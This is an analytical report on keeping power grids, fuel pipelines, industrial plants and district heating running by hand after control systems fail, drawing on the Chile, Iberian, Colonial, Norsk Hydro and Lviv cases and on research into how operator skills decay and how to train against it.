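All the organisations have backup power for their control centres, data centres and communication sites, generally from permanent generators. But substation batteries may run down during a long restart, so FERC recommended longer-lasting supplies for substations on the restart path. Some organisations have fuel contracts that promise them first priority in an emergency, and some choose fuel that keeps well or replace it regularly.

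### How much the FERC study proves

FERC (2016) had reviewed how grid organisations planned to restart after a blackout, and listed the loss of SCADA for further study. In the follow-up, which began that autumn, FERC and NERC staff read the eight organisations' plans and procedures, visited all of them and asked how they would cope with five kinds of failure. These ranged from some substations losing contact to the whole SCADA system going down, and included the loss of a generator's own control system.

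The study is good evidence about what plans and tools existed, because the investigators saw documents and promised the organisations anonymity, which probably made people franker about weaknesses. One organisation doesn't use SCADA for its restart steps and regularly practises with backup telephones, so restarting without SCADA is workable for at least that one.

The study is much weaker evidence that a typical utility could restart its grid without SCADA. FERC chose organisations that it considered competent in this field and that had experience of blackouts or severe storms, and it did not look for weaker ones. All eight that it approached agreed to take part, so refusals did not skew the sample. The organisations also knew the questions in advance. Their main claim, that they could carry out their plans, was their own judgement, and nobody tested it by switching off a control system.

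The study does not estimate the extra time either. A restart that takes 30 hours instead of 24 would be an inconvenience, but one that takes 72 would leave many hospitals needing more fuel. Both are consistent with the organisations' statement that the work would take longer.

The five failures also leave out false data. In each one, equipment stops working and the operators know it. An intruder who made some displays show the wrong breaker positions could do more harm, because a dispatcher might add a block of customers to an island that was already at its limit. Calling a crew to confirm each reading would catch this, but would add the extra minutes in the model above.

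NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), written for North American transmission companies, considers the loss of both the main and the backup control systems and describes its approach as a "spare tire". It draws on industry staff with more than 200 years of combined experience, so it provides expert judgement rather than test results.

### Chile, February 2025

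On 25 February 2025, technicians in Chile working on the communications of a line's protection system accidentally tripped two 500-kilovolt circuits. The country's grid split in two, both halves collapsed, and about 99 per cent of the country lost power. The control system of Transelec, one of the largest transmission companies, failed at the same moment.

A letter from Transelec (2025) to the national system operator describes how the company lost and recovered SCADA. The main control centre was in a substation that lost its supply at 15:16. Its batteries should have kept SCADA running, but they were faulty. The backup generator's automatic control also failed, so staff on site began starting the generator by hand at 15:20. Transelec also activated its backup control centre at another substation, but a software problem prevented SCADA from starting there, and Transelec had to call the manufacturer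 in the United States. SCADA was available again at 17:39, two hours and 23 minutes after the blackout.

The direct telephone lines to the system operator also failed at 15:16. They worked intermittently at first and were fully restored at 17:55. Transelec says mobile and satellite phones kept it in constant contact with the system operator and other companies. If so, mobile networks worked better in those hours than the organisations in the FERC study expected.

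Both sides agree that the systems failed but disagree about the harm. Velar says that the loss of SCADA at "one of the largest transmission companies" delayed the recovery by three hours. He says several regional restoration centres also lost their SCADA, so they could not see or control the black-start units and transmission equipment. Transelec answers that its crews were already at the substations and operated them locally, which allowed several power stations to connect. It also points out that the last customers got power back hours after SCADA had returned.

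That last argument is weak because a restart is a sequence, so an early delay pushes back everything that follows. The generators may still have been the bottleneck, in which case Transelec would be largely right. The operator restored 90 per cent of regulated demand (broadly, homes and small businesses) in nine hours. If no work had been done while SCADA was down, the direct delay would account for about a quarter of that time, but crews were connecting power stations by hand, so the actual share was probably smaller.

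Each side also has a reason to blame the other, because Transelec was explaining itself to the body that supervises it and the system operator was responsible for coordinating the restart. The operator has since published an independent audit of Transelec's SCADA and telecommunications, according to the trade publication Global Transmission.

Chile's plan made Transelec responsible for nine of the 17 restoration areas in Velar's table, so a loss of power in one room could affect more than half of them. The eight organisations in the FERC study had backup generators and second control centres, but so did Transelec. Transelec's staff could at least reach the generator and start it by hand, which a utility with an unstaffed control building could not do in four minutes.

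### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Unlike operators of a fully isolated grid, Spanish operators could bring in power from outside during the Iberian restart, because the lines to France and Morocco were still live at the far end. They could also start their own hydroelectric plants. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, calls the French connection crucial to the recovery. In its *Informe final sobre l'apagada del 28 abril 2025 12.33 h* (2026), the Catalan engineers' association, Enginyers Industrials de Catalunya, calls both the live connections and the self-starting hydro plants essential.

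The timeline below combines times from ENTSO-E, Red Eléctrica's account of its response, the trade publication Power Peak Digest and the Spanish government's committee of inquiry. All times are in Spanish local time.

| Time | Hours after the blackout | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:30 | 3 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3.6 | First Portuguese black-start plant succeeds |
| 17:26 | 4.9 | Second Portuguese plant succeeds |
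| 18:36 | 6 | First line between Spain and Portugal live again |
| 21:35 | 9 | Southern 400-kilovolt line between them live again |
| 00:22 | 11.8 | Portuguese transmission grid restored |
| 04:00 | 15.5 | Spanish transmission grid restored |
| 07:00 | 18.5 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand restored |
| 14:36 | 26 | End of restoration in the Spanish inquiry's chronology |

The 16 hours usually cited for Spain is the time taken to restore the transmission grid. Some customers waited longer for power, so a utility comparing its own plans with this case should check which of the two it is measuring.

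During the restoration, some lines tripped repeatedly. Some black-start units did not start, and several distribution companies and large grid users had problems communicating, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a German news report on the expert panel's findings. ENTSO-E's briefing lists the panel's recommendations on restoration, which cover black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection.

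Italy's restart also took most of a day. Its grid collapsed at about 3:30 a.m. on 28 September 2003, and Sicily did not have all its power back until that evening. An eight-hour substation battery would have run out before either the Italian or the Iberian restart was complete.

Nobody was trying to undo the operators' work during any of these restarts either, and a planner shouldn't count on that after an attack. An intruder who reopened breakers on the cranking path could have forced the operators to start over several times.

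### A restart with attackers on the network

DARPA, the US defence research agency, developed tools for a black start during a cyberattack through its RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems). In a November 2018 exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, utility staff and researchers had to restart a small isolated grid while a team of attackers worked against them.

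In the exercise, crews used real equipment whose readings they could not trust, a situation the FERC study could only ask about. The exercise was still far from a national restart, because the grid was small and purpose-built and everyone came expecting an attack. Success there would show that a method can work, but not how long a utility would need if the attack came on a holiday and its crews had to reach 60 substations.

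### What the rules require

North American rules require a great deal of preparation for black start, but they do not require practice without SCADA. McLellan, Keppeler and Singh (2017) reported in *Electric Reliability Update* that NERC asked FERC in March 2017 to approve new versions of its standards on restoration and on the loss of control centres. The new restoration standard, EOP-005-3, took effect in April 2019. Transmission operators must test each black-start unit at least once every three years and train their control room staff in restoration every year. Field staff who perform unusual switching tasks in a restart must have at least two hours of training every two years.

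A utility can meet all of these requirements with SCADA working in every exercise. FERC recommends practising restarts without SCADA but does not require it. A companion standard, EOP-008-2, requires a backup for the main control centre, which prepares operators to move to another set of screens. Chile's experience suggests they should also prepare for the second set to fail.

The European Union's code on emergency and restoration, Regulation 2017/2196, puts more weight on how long backup power lasts. It requires at least 24 hours of backup power for the voice systems used in a restart and for substations that are essential to the restart plan. That would have covered the restart of the Iberian transmission grid, with about eight hours to spare in Spain. The code also requires black-start providers to test their units at least every three years. Digital Substation reports that the panel on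 the Iberian blackout wants mandatory tests every three years and also after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulator or protection. Testing after changes matters more, because a new setting can make a unit fail before its next scheduled test. The code does not require operators to rehearse with remote control switched off.

Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard requires the system operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. The operator must have this capability by 31 December 2026. A full test would mean blacking out the country, so the evidence that the operator can meet the standard has to come from computer models and from tests of individual plants and lines.

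A time limit of this kind gives companies a reason to find their slowest step, which a rule about training hours does not. But if the models assume working SCADA, the grid could meet the target on paper and miss it after an attack. A regulator could ask for the same calculation with crews switching by hand, using times measured in drills. In the model island above, increasing the switching time from three minutes a block to ten added more than nine hours.

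## Running pipelines and industrial plants by hand

A fuel pipeline should be easier to run by hand than a power grid because it does not have to match supply to demand from second to second. Operators can stop it, leave it full and under pressure, and start it again days later. Even so, when ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its line in May 2021, the company delivered only about a tenth of its normal volume over the next four days. The pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast.

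### How people run a liquid pipeline

Each pump station on a fuel pipeline raises the pressure, which friction reduces over the next few dozen kilometres until the next station raises it again. The preamble to a US safety rule, Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), describes controllers who watch pressures, flow rates and valve positions through SCADA, then either command the equipment themselves or send people to operate it.

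Without SCADA, a pipeline needs someone at each pump station in use and at each valve that has to move. They start the pumps from a local panel, read the pressure on both sides of the station and phone the readings to the control room. The controller there decides which station should start, stop or slow down next. The pressure entering a pump has to stay high enough that the fuel does not boil inside it, and the pressure leaving it has to stay below the pipe's limit.

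The greatest danger is a sudden stop. If a valve slams shut, the moving fuel piles up against it and sends a pressure wave back along the pipe:

pressure surge = density × speed of the wave × change in flow speed

Colonial's Line 4 is 32 inches in diameter and can carry 700,000 barrels a day, according to Industrial Info Resources (2021). At that rate the fuel moves at about 2.5 metres per second. Petrol weighs about 750 kilograms per cubic metre and a pressure wave travels through the line at roughly a kilometre per second, so stopping the flow instantly would raise the pressure by about 19 bar. If the nearest pump station is 80 kilometres upstream, the wave reaches it in 80 seconds, probably before staff could finish coordinating by telephone. Relief valves and automatic pressure trips therefore have to work without the control room.

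Running the line at half its normal flow halves the pressure surge and cuts friction to between a quarter and a third of its normal level. On level ground, each pump can then push the fuel three or four times as far, so crews could leave most of the pumping stations switched off.

Running a pipeline at reduced flow can greatly cut the staff needed to operate it by hand. Suppose a company has 5,500 miles of pipeline, as Colonial does, with a pump station every 50 miles (an invented spacing). Keeping two people at each of the 110 stations around the clock, on 12-hour shifts and 42-hour weeks, would take 880 people. Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive, put its whole workforce at about 950 in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). At half flow, with a third of the stations in use, the same shifts would take about 300 people.

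### Finding a leak with telephones

Staff can look for leaks by comparing what goes into the pipe with what comes out:

leak = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume held in the pipe

Leak-detection software can compare the volumes entering and leaving a pipeline every few seconds. People making the comparison by telephone have to read the meters at both ends at the same moment. On a line carrying 1,000 cubic metres an hour, reading one meter five minutes late causes an error of about 83 cubic metres.

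Even with perfect timing, small leaks take time to find. If the errors in the readings add up to 10 cubic metres and the pipe is losing 5 cubic metres an hour, the leak will not stand out until three or four hours have passed and 15 to 20 cubic metres have escaped. Temperature changes also distort the result, because 10,000 cubic metres of petrol shrinks by about 10 cubic metres when it cools by one degree.

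A stopped pipeline is easier to check for leaks than a running one. If 10,000 cubic metres of petrol is shut in under pressure, losing one cubic metre lowers the pressure by nearly a bar, enough to see on a gauge. Cooling also lowers the pressure, so the operator needs a thermometer too.

### Why Colonial stopped

On the morning of 7 May 2021, Colonial found that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its office systems, and a control room supervisor ordered the pipeline to shut down. Blount told senators a month later that the company had not known whether the attackers had also reached its operational technology, and that even a one per cent chance of this justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). By the time of the hearing, the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers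 had reached the operational technology.

Colonial did not know at first whether somebody had attacked the pipe itself, so its staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route, over five times the length of the system. The company also doubled its usual inspection flights. At 30 miles an hour, the driving would take nearly 1,000 hours, and the drivers could not run pumps during that time.

While the pipeline was mostly idle, the company kept it under pressure so that it could restart quickly, and sent people to read the gauges on site. Blount called this "the old-school way of watching pipeline pressures".

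### The parts that ran by hand

Colonial Pipeline had some local lines back in manual operation within hours, according to its prepared testimony, published as *Colonial Press Release*. The larger Line 4, which runs from Greensboro, North Carolina, to Woodbine, Maryland, took longer. On the evening of 10 May, more than three days after the shutdown, the company's *Media Statement Update* reported that Line 4 was running under manual control "for a limited period of time while existing inventory is available". The main lines were still offline, so crews could move only the fuel already there.

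The next day the company said it had delivered about 967,000 barrels, or 41 million gallons, since the shutdown. *Latest Update on Colonial Pipeline System Disruption*, The Pine Tree's repost of the statement, lists delivery points from Atlanta to New Jersey. Colonial normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so this was about a tenth of four days' volume. Line 4 alone could have carried that much in under a day and a half. Some of the fuel may have come from tanks near the delivery points, in which case the lines that crews ran by hand carried less than a tenth.

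Colonial could perhaps have done more by hand. Blount told the senators that the operations team had discussed running the whole system manually but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker. The low figure therefore partly reflects a choice about where to put people's effort. The main restart came on Wednesday afternoon, 12 May, five days after the shutdown, and a company facing a month without its computers might have chosen differently.

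The choice also depended on who was available. Blount said many of the people who had once operated Colonial and similar infrastructure by hand had retired or were about to. He credited the manual operation Colonial did manage to the "last bit of that generation" still at the company. He did not say how many remained, or whether having more of them would have allowed the main lines to run.

### What the US rule asks for

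Federal rules already required Colonial to prepare for manual operation. Under section 195.446(c)(3) of the US federal regulations (eCFR), operators of liquid pipelines must test an "internal communication plan" that provides adequate means of operating the pipeline manually and safely. They must test it every calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months.

The rule requires the operator to test only the communication plan. A company could meet this requirement by telephoning every station and confirming that somebody answers and knows which readings to report, without ever starting a pump from a local panel. The rule also does not specify how much fuel the company should be able to move by hand, or for how many days.

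In May 2022 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) proposed penalties of nearly $1 million against Colonial. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not tested such a plan at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* quotes the agency's conclusion that Colonial "was not prepared for manual restart and operation". PHMSA also alleged that the company's improvised approach to a manual restart had put the pipeline's integrity at greater risk. The agency made these allegations in a notice of probable violation, which a company can contest before the agency issues a final order.

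Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that advises energy companies, objected that PHMSA had never set a standard for how prepared an operator should be to run manually after a cyberattack. The objection is partly fair, because the rule does not require a company to keep a given share of its fuel moving. But operators must test the communication plan regardless of why remote control has failed. If PHMSA is right about the six locations, Colonial missed a test it should have done every year.

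It is less certain that the lack of testing prolonged the shutdown. With a tested plan, the company would have known whom to call and what to ask, but the plan would not have supplied experienced operators or restored the office systems. It might have helped most in the first few hours, when the operations team was deciding whether it could realistically run the whole system by hand.

### Losing the office computers

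Colonial shut down its pipeline partly out of caution, although the pumps and their controls were apparently intact. It also needed some of its office systems back before it could restart safely. A fuel pipeline carries batches of petrol, diesel and jet fuel for many owners, one behind another in the same pipe. Operators need to know where each batch is, who owns it and when to divert it into a tank. Without this information, a crew that can run every pump may still send diesel into a petrol tank.

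Without the office systems, staff lack information about what the plant should be doing. A process-control failure takes away operators' view of the process, their control of it, or both. Paper and telephones can partly replace the missing information, but when control is lost, someone has to operate the equipment by hand.

Norsk Hydro, which the LockerGoga ransomware struck on 19 March 2019, shows how much the two kinds of loss can differ within one firm. The BBC later reported that the attack had affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites, and that retired workers had come back to some plants to help run them the old way. Hydro published regular updates by business area, which makes the case unusually easy to measure. On 26 March, a week after the attack, it reported roughly the following:

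| Business area | Output | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Normal | Little extra |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal | Little extra |
| Primary metal (smelting) | Normal | More than usual |
| Rolled products | Normal | Some extra |
| Extruded solutions, excluding building systems | 70 to 80 per cent | Extensive |
| Building systems | Almost at a standstill | Could not replace the computers |

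Smelting has to continue because the molten metal in the cells would freeze if the current stopped for more than a few hours. The product changes little from day to day, so staff can manage without constant new instructions from the office.

An extrusion plant pushes heated aluminium through a shaped die, and each order can need its own die, alloy, temperature and cutting length. If the computer that holds the orders is down, the press may still work, but nobody knows what to make. Building systems, the unit that supplies parts for windows, doors and façades, probably suffered most because its orders combine many different parts.

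Hydro's technicians were restoring systems during that week, so the 70 to 80 per cent doesn't cleanly measure what people can do without computers. In the first few days, output in extruded solutions was only about half of normal, which is probably closer to what workers achieved with paper and hand controls alone. That figure is an average across plants that kept running and plants that had stopped.

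Keeping output up was also expensive. Hydro estimated the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly in its Extruded Solutions business. A plant running at 75 per cent with extra staff, more scrap and late deliveries loses more than a quarter of its profit.

### Losing the heating controls in Lviv

In January 2024, attackers cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv for almost two days while it was below freezing outside. Dragos published the best-known analysis of the attack that July and named the malware FrostyGoop.

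District heating pipes hot water from a central plant to many buildings, and small controllers regulate the temperature and flow. The attackers sent commands to these controllers over Modbus, an old industrial protocol that does not verify who sent a command. The controllers then reported inaccurate measurements, and the system circulated water that was too cold. According to Dragos, the attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that could not send readings to the control room. Staff could no longer monitor the system from there or trust the controllers.

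Dragos reports how long the repair took but not the steps involved. Staff presumably had to reach the controllers, reload or reset them, and make sure the attackers could no longer send commands. Nothing in the account suggests that crews set valves by hand to keep the affected buildings warm in the meantime, and if they tried, the outage still lasted almost two days.

A simple cooling model shows what the delay meant. An apartment block loses heat at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside:

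indoor temperature = outdoor + (starting indoor − outdoor) × e^(−t ÷ τ)

Here t is the time since the heating stopped and τ describes how slowly the building cools. Suppose τ is 100 hours, the flats start at 20°C and it is −5°C outside (illustrative figures). The flats reach 18°C after about eight hours and 10.5°C after 48. Their pipes would take more than six days to freeze. On these figures, the two-day repair was much too slow if the planner's limit is comfort, but fast enough if the limit is frozen pipes.

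Setting valves by hand could have worked in principle, because hot water moves slowly and a building takes hours to cool. But 600 buildings are too many for a few crews. If each building had its own valve and a visit took half an hour, ten crews would need 30 hours for one round. Crews could work much faster at the heating plant or at substations that each serve many buildings, if those sites had thermometers and valves that did not depend on the controllers.

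### Comparing the cases

| Case | What failed | Share of normal output | How long | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Office systems; the company stopped the pipeline itself | At most about a tenth | Five days until the main restart | Fuel within reach of the hand-run lines, experienced staff, office systems |
| Hydro smelting, 2019 | Office systems | Normal | Extra manual work for at least a week | None visible in output |
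| Hydro extrusion, 2019 | Office systems and some production systems | About half, then 70 to 80 per cent | Still below normal after a week | Order information |
| Hydro building systems, 2019 | Office systems | Almost nothing | At least a week | Order information |
| Lviv heating, 2024 | Controllers and their readings | No effective heating in the affected buildings | Almost two days | Untrustworthy controllers; probably the number of sites |

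The percentages cannot be used to rank the workforces by skill, partly because they measure different things. Colonial's figure is for fuel delivered, Hydro's is for production, and Lviv's covers only the buildings that lost heat. Results also differed within one company during the same attack, as Hydro's smelters kept their normal output while its building systems unit almost stopped.

A more useful comparison would separate output that people could not produce from output that managers decided not to attempt. The Colonial case mixes the two because the company concentrated on repairing its computers. A two-day trial on one segment, with the SCADA link and the scheduling system off, would show how much flow a crew can maintain, how many people that takes, and whether the crew can tell where one batch ends and the next begins.

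Pipeline companies and factories can cheaply reduce their dependence on office systems by printing the batch schedule or the day's orders, and the settings each job needs, at the start of each shift and keeping the paper at the site. A printout is out of date within hours, and it would not have helped in Lviv. But it could be enough to keep an extrusion press running while technicians rebuild the computers, if the press works through the same orders for a day or two.

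## Keeping operators able to run systems by hand

Colonial and Norsk Hydro both relied partly on people who had learned to run the equipment before computers did the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, warned in 1983 that such skills would disappear.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then something is usually wrong with the process, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation, but they have had less practice because the computer normally runs the process.

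She described how this loss of skill appears in a process plant. An experienced operator moves a process to a new target with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around it. Someone who has only watched screens for years may control the process like a beginner again, making an adjustment, waiting for the result, and struggling to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or their own misjudgement. The waiting adds to the delay T in the delay test, so an operator who is out of practice may lose control of a process that a practised one could hold.

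Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without practice. Bainbridge thought that people learn how a plant behaves by running it, and that they forget much of what they hear in a classroom if they never apply it. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has no time for this, and the automatic controller may have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could.

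Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Blount told the Senate much the same about Colonial 38 years later. Bainbridge also concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The Ukrainian companies got much of their practice from frequent outages.

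Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies and has no new experiment, so the evidence on how fast skills fade has to come from elsewhere.

### How quickly skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) also found substantial losses in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, which covered 53 articles.

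If accuracy kept falling in a straight line, a crew would lose about nine tenths of its gain between annual drills, and a little under half between drills six months apart. These figures are averages over very different tasks, and a technician who has switched breakers for 20 years probably keeps far more. But annual drills seem too rare for people who learned the job recently.

Because accuracy fades faster than speed, an out-of-practice crew may work at nearly its old pace but make more mistakes. A drill that only times the crew would miss those mistakes. According to the meta-analysis, people also relearn during testing, which makes their memory look better than it was. A utility should therefore record the crew's first attempt, including the errors, since there is no practice run in a real emergency.

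### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to steer.

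The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. On arrival, pilots flying without either aid missed the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio beacon, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots remembered how to work the equipment but often failed to check where they were and what had to happen next.

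The researchers also disabled the failure warnings and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 noticed something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

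In a utility, closing a breaker by hand is like tuning the beacon, and tracking a growing island by telephone is like the navigation. If the comparison holds, field crews can keep their switching skills with occasional practice, while dispatchers need to practise more often. Both need exercises with false readings they have not seen before.

The comparison is limited because these pilots had flown more than 600 hours in the past year and had all learned to fly by hand, whereas a technician hired after a utility automated its stations may never have run one manually. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for the pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

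Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This may be because following the computer's work helps preserve the skill, or because inattentive pilots make more mistakes in general.

### Which refreshers help

In the experiment closest to a waterworks, described in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The start-up took at least 13 steps, and the students had three or four minutes to complete it. Training lasted two hours. A week later, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour, and in the third week everyone started the plant again without help.

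The table shows the average mistakes in that last test as a percentage of possible mistakes. The groups had averaged between 11 and 27 per cent at the end of the first session.

| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps that depend on a reading | Two jobs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs with the manual | 26 | 35 | 35 |
| One run as a test | 39 | 60 | 48 |
| Paper-style exercises on the procedure | 42 | 60 | 43 |
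| None | 53 | 67 | 64 |

The practice group did best on all three tasks, but its lead over the test group was statistically clear only for the task in the middle column. The practice group ran the plant four times and the test group once, so repetition may explain the difference. Students with no refresher had forgotten a great deal within two weeks. Experienced operators would presumably forget more slowly, but utilities leave them much longer than two weeks without a refresher.

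In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested refresher training in the chemical industry. After training in virtual reality, 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors in emergency scenarios and responded faster. In a second trial, 45 people attended three short sessions on teamwork skills and used more of those skills afterwards. The researchers compared them only with their own earlier scores, so some of the gain may come from knowing what the assessors were looking for.

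Refresher training can be inexpensive. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review by Kluge and others, reports that even watching a video can help people recall a skill. It also reports that less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises than from going over the material in their heads. A utility with little time for on-site practice should therefore give most of it to its least experienced staff.

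### Doctors who had worked with AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

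The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the study was not randomised, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could still explain some of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it.

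Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The less experienced doctors' rate also did not change significantly from before to after.

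Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once people work unaided again. The Polish study is more relevant to utilities, whose staff need to cope in the first hours after the automation fails. But in both studies the AI only helped doctors notice things, and the doctors handled the instrument themselves throughout. The results may apply to control-room staff who rely on alarms to spot faults, but they are weak evidence about whether a crew can start a pump by hand.

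### What is known about infrastructure operators

None of these studies tested the people who run grids, pipelines or waterworks, and there is little direct evidence about them. Blount gave no numbers for the retirements at Colonial, and the FERC study mentions a few drills without SCADA but gives no times for them.

A utility can collect its own figures in an afternoon by asking each operator when they last ran a site by hand, for how long, and whether anything was wrong with the site at the time. It can then compare the answers with retirement dates. If 12 of 30 operators have real manual experience and three of those 12 retire each year, the last one will leave in four years, and the utility has until then to have them teach the others.

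### Choosing the training

| Training | What it tests | What it misses | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom or tabletop exercise | Whether staff know the plan and who may give orders | Whether anyone can do the work | Almost none |
| Simulator | Diagnosis, the order of steps, rare and dangerous faults | Stuck handles, missing keys, travel | None to customers |
| Live drill at one site | The equipment, the crew and the telephone link | Many sites failing at once | A switching mistake, or an injury |
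| Full shift by hand | Handovers, tiredness, queues of calls, record-keeping | An intruder who is still active | A real fault while the automation is off |

Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. A utility shouldn't plan to run its fastest functions by hand, so it can usually avoid buying an expensive, realistic simulator. Instructors can't program a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

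A live drill should start on equipment that is out of service, with the crew following the utility's normal safety rules. Once crews can do that, they can move to a pump with an installed spare or a feeder that another line can supply. To test whether the crew checks readings against a second instrument, the instructor can hand them a card with a false meter reading instead of tampering with a real meter.

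A full-shift drill needs to cover only one district. The dispatcher running the district works without screens, while a second dispatcher watches the real screens and has the authority to end the drill at any moment. Protection relays and safety trips stay on. The shift should include a handover, because the incoming dispatcher then has to work out the state of the network from someone else's notes.

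Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there, so some operators might welcome this.

### What drills cost

Suppose a utility has 30 operators and gives each of them two eight-hour drills a year. That takes 30 × 2 × 8 = 480 operator-hours, about a quarter of one full-time job. The utility has to pay for about that many extra hours, either as overtime for the operators who attend or as pay for colleagues who cover their shifts. If operators train in groups of five, there are 12 drill days a year, and two instructors on each day add 192 hours. At $60 an hour, the 672 hours cost about $40,000 (the rate and the other figures in this example are invented).

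Little of that time is hands-on practice. If driving, briefing and making the site safe take three hours, each group has five hours left, or one hour per person at the controls. Each operator therefore gets two hours of practice a year. Four half-day drills would take the same 480 operator-hours but give each operator only 48 minutes a year, because each drill would need the same three hours of preparation.

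The two long drills, with a short session between them, are better value. A half-hour simulator session midway between drills adds 30 operator-hours a year and cuts the longest gap without practice from six months to three. Bainbridge's suggestion of twenty minutes of hands-on control per operator per week would take 460 operator-hours over 46 weeks, though these fall within shifts that the utility already pays for.

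Live drills also cause some outages. If crews make 20 switching operations on each of 12 drill days a year, and one operation in 500 wrongly cuts off 2,000 customers for half an hour, the drills would cause about 480 customer-hours of outage a year. In the worked example of a blackout affecting 225,000 customers, crews working at half speed added 562,500 customer-hours. If drills prevented even a tenth of that, they would prevent more outage time than they caused if such a blackout happened more than about once in 120 years. This leaves out injuries to staff, which are a better reason than outages to begin drills on de-energized equipment.

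### What officials ask, and who checks

In their joint fact sheet, CISA and its partners call the ability to return to manual control vital immediately after an incident. They recommend that operators test their business continuity plans, their backups and their ability to run as an island, but they set no deadline, don't say how often or for how long to drill, and don't provide for anyone to inspect the results.

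The fact sheet links each of its other four recommendations, such as changing default passwords, to numbered federal cybersecurity goals, but it links manual operation to none. A utility could claim to have followed the advice whether it had talked through a manual restart in a meeting or run a district by hand for a shift.

Regulators do check narrower duties. US pipeline regulators proposed penalties against Colonial partly over missed tests of its communication plan, and North American grid operators must meet minimum training requirements for restoration. Neither rule requires a company to show that it can run by hand for a day. CISA's trial assessments of running in isolation could come closer to testing this, but CI Fortify is voluntary. Vogel and colleagues note that the chemical industry has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

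Casner and colleagues write that US pilots may not fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity. A utility could similarly remove people from its manual call-out list if they haven't operated a site by hand in the past six months, without waiting for a regulator to require it.

### Signs that the ability exists only on paper

An auditor, a new manager or a regulator can look for these signs:

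- The drill records contain no failures. Crews who practise realistically find jammed handles, missing keys and wrong phone numbers, so a clean file suggests an easy drill or a careless record.
- The same two or three people do the switching in every drill, and the call-out list assumes that 30 can.
- Every drill has taken place in daylight, on an announced date, at the site nearest the depot.
- The control room's screens stayed on during the exercise, and the dispatcher looked at them.
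- The written procedure refers to a panel that the utility has since removed, or starts with a login to the system that is supposed to have failed.
- Nobody can say how long the utility could keep going by hand, or which customers it would stop serving first.
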